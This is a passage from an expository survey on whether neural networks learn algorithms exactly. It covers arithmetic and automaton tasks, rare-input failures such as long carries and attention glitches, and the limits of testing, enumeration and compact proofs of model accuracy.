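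Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained larger Neural GPUs, first on binary numbers, then in base 4, then on decimals. These networks made errors on fewer than 1% of random multiplications of two 100-digit numbers, counting any wrong digit as an error. Yet a network of this kind could solve 2 × 2 and fail when 99 zeros preceded each 2. The zeros don't change the product, and long multiplication handles them correctly. One trained network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded this way. The printed examples show no obvious pattern. Padded 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 came out right, while 2 × 1, 2 × 2, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 came out wrong.

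A random 100-digit string begins with 99 zeros with probability 10⁻⁹⁹, so random tests would practically never expose this error. Networks trained from different random starting points failed on different padded pairs. Price and colleagues infer that averaging several networks would remove the problem, which suggests that training left the behaviour on these inputs largely to chance.

Long carries caused more persistent errors. In 999 + 1, the carry from the last column travels through all the others. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, or to 1 in binary. For random digits, the probability of this is 1/10 in decimal and 1/2 in binary, so a carry runs through k further columns with a probability of 10^(−k) or 2^(−k). The addition networks were right on more than 99% of random sums much longer than those in training, but they typically failed when a carry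 ran for more than about 20 binary digits or 6 decimal ones. Both limits correspond to a probability of about one in a million, so the networks had learned to carry about as far as carries regularly ran in their training data.

Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit but did not remove it. The training numbers had 20 digits, and the networks learned to carry across 20 digits but usually not across 30. Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition model from 1,121 random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for 5.5%, with a maximum of 112. A rough extrapolation suggested that finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

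The best of these networks is correct on a much larger domain than the rest, but all of them would pass the same random test, so their accuracy on typical inputs doesn't distinguish them.

### Shortcuts that agree with the rule on typical inputs

Transformers have since replaced such architectures in most language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than its input has symbols, so it can't process a long input one symbol per layer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, asked what it does instead. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. The easiest example is parity, where the machine reads zeros and ones and its state records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

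The obvious way to check whether a string has an odd number of 1s is to read it in order and flip a state at every 1. A shallow transformer can instead count the 1s in parallel and then look up whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. They prove that transformers can simulate every automaton with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and that for many automata a constant depth is enough. These shortcuts can be exactly right, so the errors described below are not due to a limit on what the architecture can represent.

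Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. They acknowledge that there are far too many possible sequences to check whether any of the networks was exact, but they suspected that errors would occur at counts that were rare in the training data. A network that counts first and then looks up the parity has to learn the parity of each count separately, and it sees fewer examples of the rare counts.

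In the training data for parity, each symbol had a one-half probability of being a 1. A sequence of 100 symbols usually has between 40 and 60 ones. The probability of more than 80 is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even a million training sequences would be very unlikely to include such a sequence. When Liu and colleagues made ones more or less common in the test sequences, the networks' accuracy fell, and a breakdown by the number of ones supported the explanation that they failed on unfamiliar counts. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, maintained perfect accuracy.

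In machine learning, "shortcut" also means a rule that gives correct answers on the training data but fails elsewhere. Liu and colleagues connect the two meanings. Counting is a valid way to compute parity, but it introduces an intermediate variable, the count, that the step-by-step procedure doesn't have. If training covers only some values of the count, the network learns an incomplete version of the algorithm that still gives correct answers on typical inputs.

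The same transformers also lost accuracy sharply on sequences longer than 100 symbols, while the LSTM again stayed perfect. One possible cause was that transformers label each position in the input, and training had not covered the labels beyond 100. Randomly shifting the labels during training, so that it covered later ones too, improved the results but did not make them perfect. Longer sequences also contain counts that did not appear in training, and shifting the labels does not change that.

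Training the transformer to output the state after each symbol, with its attention biased toward recent positions, solved both problems in the tests. The network can then read the previous state and update it, as the LSTM does. This makes the network slower, because the number of steps again grows with the length of the input.

### Attention glitches

A network can fail even at remembering a single bit, the simplest task of this kind. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) designed a language with three instructions, "write", "ignore" and "read", each followed by a 0 or a 1. The bit after a "read" must match the bit after the most recent "write", and the bits after an "ignore" are distractions. They regard every model below 100% accuracy as faulty, because small errors accumulate when a larger computation repeats the same operation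 many times.

The transformers were trained on sequences of 512 symbols, or 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". On 1,000 new sequences of this kind, with 26,508 bits to recall, all but a few transformers whose training had not converged made no errors, and so had solved the task by the usual standard.

Liu and colleagues then tested the same networks on two kinds of sequence that are possible but rare in the training data. In sparse sequences, 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so the relevant bit was often far back. The chance of 100 instructions in a row without a "write" is 37% in these sequences, compared with about 1 in 38,000 under the training distribution. In dense sequences, only 10% of the instructions were "ignore" and the stored bit kept changing. Over more than 300,000 recalls in each kind of sequence, most of the transformers made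 scattered errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The error rate varied between networks that differed only in random seed, and even between stages of one training run.

An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the main transformer, made no errors on either set in any of 100 runs, even though it was trained on a twentieth as many examples. An LSTM has a running memory, so it can easily store one bit and overwrite it when a "write" arrives. A transformer has to search the earlier positions for the latest "write" every time it reads.

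A transformer uses attention to retrieve a bit from an earlier position. For each earlier position, an attention head computes a score, which softmax turns into a weight. The head then takes a weighted average of what the positions contain. Suppose the correct position scores 5 points higher than all the others, which are tied. Among 50 positions, its weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + 49), or 75%. Among 500, it is only 23%. If the head simply averaged the bits, and two thirds of the other 499 positions held the wrong one, the average would be closer to the wrong bit. Few random sequences are so lopsided, so a test on typical sequences could miss the weakness. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this dilution for attention with parameters of limited size, and offer it as one of several possible causes of errors.

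Dilution can't explain all the failures, because the networks also failed on dense sequences, where the last "write" is close by. A head can also give nearly all its attention to the wrong position. When two earlier positions both contain a "write", the head must attend to the later one, and only their position labels distinguish them. In a simplified model, Liu and colleagues show that the position labels can shift attention to the wrong position unless the weights satisfy an exact condition. They observed something like this in a small transformer trained on sequences of 500 symbols. On a sequence of 834 symbols, its attention was correct at first but then drifted away from the last "write", which received almost none of it near the end.

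Limited numerical precision makes long inputs even harder. When a head spreads its attention evenly over T positions, one extra 1 in the input changes the average by 1/T. In the common 16-bit half-precision format, neighbouring numbers between one half and one are 1/2,048 apart, so beyond roughly 2,000 positions, consecutive counts can round to the same value if the average is stored as a single number. A network can avoid this by spreading the information over many numbers, but it has to learn to do so.

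Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to find ways to prevent these errors. Penalising diffuse attention cut the error rate by about a factor of ten, but some of the resulting networks focused their attention on the wrong "write". More data of the same kind, longer training and larger networks helped somewhat, but often reduced errors on sparse sequences while increasing them on dense ones. Including sparse and dense sequences in the training data worked by far the best. In 6 of 25 runs with such a mixture, the researchers detected no errors on any of the three kinds of sequence they tested.

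They suggest that such glitches cause some of the factual errors large language models make, but they did not test this hypothesis and say it is hard even to state precisely. Their evidence from language models is thin and comes from models that date from 2022 or earlier. These models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, had to track a light switch through a story in which Alice flips the switch and Bob eats fruit. Larger models did better, but all of them got worse as the story grew longer.

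### Why multiplication is harder to learn than addition

Training produced a nearly correct solution in the flip-flop experiments, but with multiplication it can stall far from one. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers and produce the answer directly, last digit first. It got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

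Their explanation starts from the arithmetic. Number the digits of the factors a and b from the right, starting at 0, and let r be the carry. The k-th digit of the product is

c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10, where s_k is the sum of a_i · b_j over all i + j = k.

The last digit, c_0, depends on one product of digits, while c_3 depends directly on four products and, through the carries, on six more. To get a middle digit right, the network must multiply pairs of digits from all over the input and keep track of the total.

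During training, the network quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later c_2. It never learned the other four of the eight digits, c_3 to c_6. Their loss stopped falling, even though they were the only digits still producing any training signal. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had settled into a local optimum, a solution that no small change to the parameters improves, without forming the long-range connections it needed. Guessing the four unlearned digits succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts.

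The same two-layer architecture reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues changed the training method. They started with examples that included the intermediate steps of long multiplication, then removed these steps a few at a time until only the question and the answer remained. The resulting network multiplied pairs of digits in its first layer, stored the products at different input positions, and retrieved the relevant ones in its second layer. In another experiment, they left out the written steps and trained the network to keep a running sum that a simple linear function could read from its activations. This also led to perfect accuracy. The architecture was therefore capable of the task, but ordinary training had failed to find the solution.

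*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It argues that digits that must be combined are far apart only because we write numbers in a line. If we lay out the products of digits in a two-dimensional grid, every step of long multiplication involves neighbours, and the paper reports that a network with 321 parameters is enough. Both positions hold that transformers have the wrong starting point for this task, but they disagree on whether to fix this with better guidance in training or a better representation of the problem. Choosing a better representation requires someone to know the structure of the task in advance.

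### Arithmetic in current language models

Large language models learn arithmetic mostly as a by-product of training on text. In 2023, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4 failing to add two 16-digit numbers, though they had chosen the example to show a failure. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested addition systematically in *AI-rithmetic*. They generated 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 sums in all, and asked each model for just the answer. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025.

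Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made noticeable errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually computed the sum with a short program. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't use the program or because it copied the result incorrectly.

Two kinds of error account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In the first, the model shifts one of the numbers by a few places, as if it had misaligned the columns. In the second, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Bie and colleagues call such columns close carries.

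The shifts often have a mundane cause. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left, with one or two digits left over at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, with a peak in accuracy at every third length. A 60-digit sum can therefore be easier for it than a 59-digit one, which wouldn't be true for a person or a program that adds column by column.

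Errors on close carries are more like random slips. Bie and colleagues found them largely consistent with a model in which each close carry goes wrong independently with the same probability p. The chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then (1 − p)^n. In random addition, about 19% of columns are close carries, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 of them. With a p of 1%, a network would get about 96% of 20-digit sums right but only about 83% of 100-digit ones. It can fail more often on longer sums even if they contain nothing unfamiliar, whereas the Neural GPU's errors depended on carries longer than those in training.

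A model does much better if it can write out intermediate steps before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared several models at high and low reasoning settings. It counted an answer as correct if the first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Addition, least reasoning | Addition, most reasoning | Multiplication, least reasoning | Multiplication, most reasoning |
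|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |

GPT-5 went from failing at multiplication six times out of seven to failing about once in 45. This is a large improvement, but the model is still far from solving the task on every input.

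Newer models have since raised the limit. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but five-digit multiplication remains beyond frontier models under the same restriction.

A mechanistic explanation of how a language model adds usually concerns what happens inside the network between the question and the first token of the answer. The settings with the least reasoning are closest to this, and the models are least reliable in them. When a system writes out its steps or runs a program, a high score supports a claim about the whole system, but the network inside it may still add badly.

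### Better data, formats and architectures

Each repair so far has needed more than extra random examples. Adding rare sequences to the training data removed most attention glitches, and keeping a written record of the state repaired the automata. The right format depends on the task. When Price and colleagues wrote one number above the other with the columns aligned, small Neural GPUs learned addition more easily but multiplication less easily.

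The strongest result on length combines several of these changes. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a newer design called Mamba, to do long addition step by step using an external memory tool. After demonstrations with five-digit numbers, both added 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, without error. Without the tool, or without the written steps, the networks generalized little or not at all beyond the lengths they were trained on. The successful networks had learned a short routine for adding a single column, which stays the same however long the number is.

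György and colleagues tried a similar change on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from some facts and if-then rules. Earlier research had found that a transformer could reach near-perfect accuracy on puzzles from one random generator but do badly on puzzles from another, even though both generators covered the whole space of puzzles. György and colleagues trained their transformer to write out each deduction. Its accuracy was 1.0 on puzzles from the training generator and 0.999 on those from the other. They conclude that writing out the steps worked well, but that the transformer still did not learn the task exactly.

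György and colleagues also consider the objection that the goal doesn't need to change. Models have improved enormously as developers added data wherever a new test exposed a weakness, and developers may eventually collect the examples that determine the right rule. György and colleagues concede that this might happen, but reply that people have so far kept finding new errors of the same kind, and that even an unlikely mistake can be unacceptable in systems with real responsibilities. The flip-flop experiments partly support both sides. Training on rare sequences brought some networks to zero detected errors, but the researchers knew which sequences were rare because they had designed the language themselves.

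## How can correctness on every input be checked or proved?

Liu and colleagues' transformers recalled every bit in 1,000 ordinary flip-flop sequences, but most of the transformers still made errors on rarer sequences. A short calculation shows how high the error rate could still be after a test with no errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network gets a share p of all inputs wrong, and we test it on n inputs drawn independently at random. It passes every test with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

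(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A network with a higher error rate than this would pass the test less than one time in 20. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2022) calls the formula the rule of three and describes it as very accurate for large n. The rule is familiar in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read about an operation with no reported complications.

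For the flip-flop test, the bound is 0.3% of ordinary sequences. Here n is the number of sequences (1,000) rather than the number of bits in them (26,508), because recalls within one sequence aren't independent.

A million random tests without an error lower the bound on the error rate to three per million, so about 30,000 of the 10 billion five-digit additions could still be wrong. Lowering the bound to less than one wrong sum would take about 30 billion random tests. That is three times the number of possible sums, so checking every sum once would take fewer tests.

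### Addition transformers and rare carries

Quirke and Neo trained 46 small transformers to add, subtract or do both, and tested each on a million questions. Twenty-nine made fewer than ten errors, and nine of the 16 addition-only models made none. For a model that made no errors, they report an upper limit of 3.69 errors per million. This is higher than 3 per million because their 95% interval leaves out 2.5% on each side, and −ln(0.025) is 3.69.

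These limits apply to the mix of questions in the test. Long carry chains are rare in random addition questions. Quirke and Neo put the frequency of the deepest class of chains in ten-digit questions at about 3 in 10,000, so a million random questions would include about 300 of them. If the model answered all 300 correctly, the rule of three would only show that its error rate within that class is below about 1%. A carry that starts in the last column of a fifteen-digit sum and runs through the other 14 has a probability of 0.45 × 10⁻¹⁴, so a million random questions would almost certainly not include one.

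Quirke and Neo knew about this weakness because their early models failed on such sums. They generated 60% of the training data to emphasise known hard cases, for example by changing some digits so that their columns added to 9. A tester can also target hard cases by drawing a fixed number of questions from each class, which gives every class its own bound. But someone has to think of the classes first, and few people would have thought to test a Neural GPU on 2 × 2 with 99 zeros in front of each 2.

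Evidence about the mechanism can help with inputs that nobody tested. Quirke and Neo describe an addition algorithm that sorts columns into three kinds. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always produces a carry, one that adds up to 8 or less never does, and one that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. The algorithm reads a group of columns from the left, and the first column that doesn't add up to 9 determines whether a carry leaves the group. In 555 + 448, the first two columns add up to 9 and the last to 13, so a carry runs all the way through and the answer is 1003. This procedure is exact no matter how many columns in a row add up to 9.

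An automated search found components for every step of this algorithm in all 27 accurate models that can add. In a five-digit model, Quirke and Neo kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept a random set of 48 components instead. In four models, they also swapped activations between questions that differed only in the carry that decided a digit, and only that digit of the answer changed.

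This gives some reason to expect correct answers on long chains that the test missed, but it doesn't prove that the answers are correct. The 94% fell to 62% when the researchers used a harsher replacement than averages. The search also found the full set of components in a 12-digit model that got three questions in a million wrong, so a network can contain all the parts of an exact algorithm and still make mistakes.

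### Checking every input

When a task has few enough possible inputs, correctness can be checked by running the network on all of them. Yip and colleagues trained networks for 10,000 passes through the training data to add modulo 59, choosing that number so that the networks would be correct on all 3,481 pairs. A network can look fully trained and still fail such a check. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 97. Their average accuracy on the roughly 6,600 pairs held out of training was 99.98%, which is an average of one or two errors per network.

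A counting task shows more clearly what enumeration can catch. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies Transformer Programs, which are transformers restricted so that researchers can convert them into readable Python code. In the task, the network replaces each item in a list with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. One trained program scored 100% on its test set but answered 6 in every position when given seven copies of 4. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly. It could not output 7 because no training example had required that answer, so 7 was missing from its list of possible outputs.

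Lee and colleagues then ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 lists of one to seven items drawn from six symbols. It was wrong on 42 of them, each with a symbol that occurred six or seven times. A uniform random test of 1,000 lists would miss all 42 errors about 88% of the time. Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts to the training data and retrained the network from five random seeds. All five networks were right on all 335,922 lists. The task-solving assumption is therefore true of these networks on that domain, though the check doesn't cover lists of eight items.

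Such a result holds only for the exact network checked. During training, a Transformer Program mixes several options at each step, and the conversion to code keeps only one. In one addition experiment, the network got 90.5% of complete answers right before conversion, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%.

Lee and colleagues also used Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. The constraints describe the network, the domain and the task, and a solution is an input x on which the argmax output differs from T(x). If Z3 finds one, the researchers run the network on it to confirm the error. If Z3 shows that none exists, the network is correct on the whole domain, provided the constraints are accurate. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver in a similar way to check whether a circuit and a reference program make the same decision throughout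 a declared domain, and explicitly doesn't attempt to verify whole language models. Solvers avoid running the network on each input, but they can still take too long, and Lee and colleagues could check only small domains.

Enumeration also gives no insight into how the network works. Interpretability could help, because someone who understands the mechanism should be able to get a guarantee from fewer calculations.

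### Shorter proofs from knowledge of the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on networks that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. This task has 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), the largest case they could still enumerate. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each with one attention head and no other processing layers. Accuracy over all inputs averaged 99.92%, or about 13,000 errors per network.

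Their proofs have two parts. The first is a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, along with a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any network with this design. The second is a record of running the program on one particular network. Since the record makes up nearly all of the proof, the number of arithmetic operations in the run is a good measure of the proof's length. Enumerating every input gives the longest proof and the exact accuracy. A program that always returns zero is at the other extreme, and its bound is valid but useless.

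The networks' attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, so in the input 63, 62, 62, 62, the 63 gets a little over half of the attention. Copying works less well for the smallest numbers, roughly those up to 6, but only slightly more than 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

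Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to reduce the number of cases. Because the head's output is a weighted average of what the four positions contribute, they could prove that it is enough to check simple inputs, meaning those with at most three different numbers. For example, the network is right on 50, 12, 30, 7 if it is right on 50, 12, 12, 7, on 50, 30, 30, 7, and on the other simple inputs made from these numbers with 50 as the largest and 7 in last place. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. By assuming the worst about the order of the numbers, they avoided checking each order separately.

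A further step reduced the growth to roughly the square. Because small numbers get so little attention, Gross and colleagues grouped together all those well below the largest one and assumed that each was as harmful as the worst of the group. This also required them to bound different parts of the network separately, which can make the bound much less accurate. Suppose one part contributes −10y to a score and another contributes 10y + z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The total is z, so it is never below 0. Minimising the two parts separately gives −10 for the first and 0 for the second, for a bound of −10, because it uses y = 1 in the first part and y = 0 in the second. To reduce this error, they moved the average effect of y from the second part to the first before minimising, which in this example restores the correct bound of 0.

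| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than enumeration, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Proofs of similar length also gave different bounds for different networks. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. These proofs gave higher accuracy bounds for networks where this was closer to true.

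None of the shorter proofs shows that a network solves its task on every input. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows for nearly 800,000 wrong answers, far more than the networks actually gave. To rule out even one error on N inputs, the proved accuracy has to exceed 1 − 1/N, which for these networks means more than 99.999994%. Enumeration showed that the average network made some errors, so no valid proof could have reached that figure for it. The method would have to be tried on networks without errors to find out how often a short proof can reach 100%.

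### Errors that add up

Gross and colleagues call one main obstacle to such proofs "compounding structureless errors." The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so ignoring the rest introduces little error. But calculating the full product takes time. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying, and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting accuracy bound worthless.

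Worst cases grow quickly because the errors in them add up instead of canceling. If 32 small errors of equal size have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times as large as one of them. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the sum is 32 times as large. After four such steps in a row, the worst case is about a thousand times the typical one. To rule it out, we would need to know why the errors don't all have the same sign, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

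Deeper networks have the same problem from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a proof from a crosscoder, which describes the activations of a network's layers using a set of learned features. The error bound at each layer is the previous layer's bound times the layer's Lipschitz constant, plus any new error the description introduces. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If it is 2 in each of ten layers, an error in the first layer's input could grow by a factor of 1,024.

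### Numerical integration in a ReLU layer

The networks that Gross and colleagues studied had attention but no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the type of layer that does much of the non-linear processing in most networks. Yip and colleagues studied an MLP layer with 512 neurons in networks that add modulo 59. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

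They found that most neurons respond mainly to one frequency k, and that the neurons for each frequency differ in their phase φ, the point on the circle where their response peaks. With w = 2πk/59, the layer's contribution to the score of candidate c is, up to a scaling factor, a sum over neurons of

ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ).

If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, this sum approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. The area has an exact formula:

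∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the score that the Clock gives to c, so the layer produces the correct pattern of scores by numerical integration.

This explanation gives a single error bound for all inputs. For any a, b and c, the curve's slope with respect to φ stays between −2 and 2, so a rectangle of width v whose height is the curve's value at its midpoint has an error of at most v²/2. With 128 evenly spaced neurons, the total error would be at most 2π²/128, or about 0.15, compared with a peak of 0.67. Calculating the bound requires only the neurons' positions, so the work grows with the number of neurons, not the number of input pairs.

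The neurons in real networks are less evenly spaced, and their two phases don't match perfectly. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the proved bounds on the relative error ranged from 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. They attribute the gap to effects that would have taken too much computation to calculate, such as neighbouring errors that partly cancel. The bounds still show that the explanation has some content, because knowing nothing about the layer would give a bound of 100%. However, the bounds concern the layer's output and don't guarantee that the network gives the right answer.

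### The margin argument

An error bound guarantees a correct answer if it is small enough relative to the correct candidate's lead. Suppose an ideal formula gives the correct candidate a lead of at least m over every other candidate, and each of the network's scores differs from the formula by at most δ. The correct candidate's score can fall by at most δ and a wrong candidate's can rise by at most δ, so the lead in the network is at least m − 2δ. If δ is less than m/2, this lead is positive and the argmax output is correct. If δ is less than m/2 on every input, the task-solving assumption is true.

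For a Clock with a single frequency modulo 113, the strongest wrong candidate is one step away from the correct one on the dial. The margin is then

m = 1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015,

so a deviation of only 0.0008 on a scale from −1 to 1 could change the answer. The choice of k makes no difference, since it only determines which wrong candidate is one step away.

With several frequencies, the margin is the number of frequencies minus the highest total for any wrong candidate. The table shows the margin for frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' main network, with equal weights for simplicity.

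| Frequencies k | Correct candidate's score | Margin | Deviation must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.41 | 1.2 |

With five frequencies, the margin is almost half of the top score. This leaves a lot of room for imprecise weights.

The margin can also depend on the input. In the Pizza, the alternative to the Clock that Zhong and colleagues described, the network averages the positions of a and b on the circle. If the two positions are nearly opposite, their average is close to the centre, and all scores for that frequency are close to zero. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This secondary response favours the correct answer for exactly the pairs on which the main one fails, so an analysis that ignored it as noise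 would underestimate the margin for those pairs.

The argument requires the largest deviation across all inputs and candidates, but researchers often report an average instead. For example, Nanda and colleagues' formula explains 95% of the variance in their network's 1.4 million scores, but any one of those scores could still be far from the formula's value.

### Idealised networks and trained weights

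The calculation in the table concerns a formula, and several theorems about modular addition have the same character. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, assume that every neuron computes a perfect cosine wave and that the network adds up m waves whose frequencies are chosen at random. For addition modulo n, they prove that the correct answer leads every other by more than δ·m with probability at least ρ if

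m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Here δ is the required lead per frequency. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, six frequencies are enough. If n is a thousand times larger, twelve are enough. This explains how a network can work with few frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues found that the number in trained networks grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Their theorem doesn't show that a given trained network is correct, because the network's neurons are not perfect waves.

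Swaroop constructed networks by hand from waves with random phases and proved that their accuracy becomes perfect as the number of neurons goes to infinity, but the proof guarantees nothing at any finite size. One version, with cosine waves and ReLU, reached 13% accuracy with 32 neurons, 97.9% with 256 and 99.99% with 512. The trained networks had 256 neurons and reached 99.98%, better than the constructed networks of that size.

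He also trained networks on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong. Their accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.4%, but it rose to 95.8% when he replaced their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases. A theorem about the ideal version would have been nearly useless for predicting the trained networks' answers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, connected the two with the margin argument. Their networks take two reorderings of five objects and must output the result of performing both. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. A verifier program constructs an idealised network from the trained weights and a proposed explanation. It then calculates a lower bound on the idealised network's margin and an upper bound on the distance between the two networks' scores.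 If the margin on a pair is large enough compared with that distance, the trained network must be right on that pair.

Symmetry makes the proof shorter than enumeration. In the idealised network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer, just as the Clock's scores depend only on a + b − c. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues also required the verifier to give a valid bound even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it wrong.

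For 45% of the networks, they proved an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time enumeration takes. With explanations from earlier research on the same task, they could not prove anything useful. A bound of 95% still allows up to 720 wrong pairs, so it does not establish the task-solving assumption, as was also the case for Gross and colleagues' networks.

Since then, progress has mostly been toward narrower guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention for every small perturbation of a single input, for example that a head keeps attending most to the same positions. This shows that an explanation isn't specific to that exact input, but it doesn't cover inputs farther away or show that the network's answer is correct. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both accuracy proofs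 and methods that find circuits with provable guarantees still work only on small models.

### Estimates instead of proofs

If worst-case errors grow too fast, one can give up the guarantee and calculate the network's likely accuracy instead. Gross and colleagues suggest this as a possible approach, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made it a research programme. ARC's researchers derive the figure from the network's weights, without running the network on sample inputs, and call it a mechanistic estimate.

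To test such methods, they released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. They mostly studied networks that read a list of real numbers and return the position of the second largest. These networks can't be checked by enumeration because they have infinitely many possible inputs.

The smallest of these networks has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller one. ARC's researchers found that its decision depends on a weighted difference between the numbers. In some regions, the two weights should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹, which can make the network choose the wrong number when the two are very close. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Knowing the mechanism therefore disproves the task-solving assumption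 and identifies the inputs on which the network fails. The researchers could also write down ten weights that are right every time (ignoring ties), because with those weights the two hidden neurons compute exactly how far each number exceeds the other.

The method quickly gets harder as networks grow. ARC's researchers think they more or less understand a 32-parameter network with 98.5% accuracy, and their estimate of its accuracy takes about as much computing as random sampling for the same precision. For a 432-parameter network with 95.3% accuracy, they identified what several neurons compute but couldn't turn this into an adequate estimate. Testing this network on 10,000 random inputs would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points (one standard error). The researchers say that matching that precision from the weights alone would be a major breakthrough.

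## What do a network's errors reveal about the algorithm it runs?

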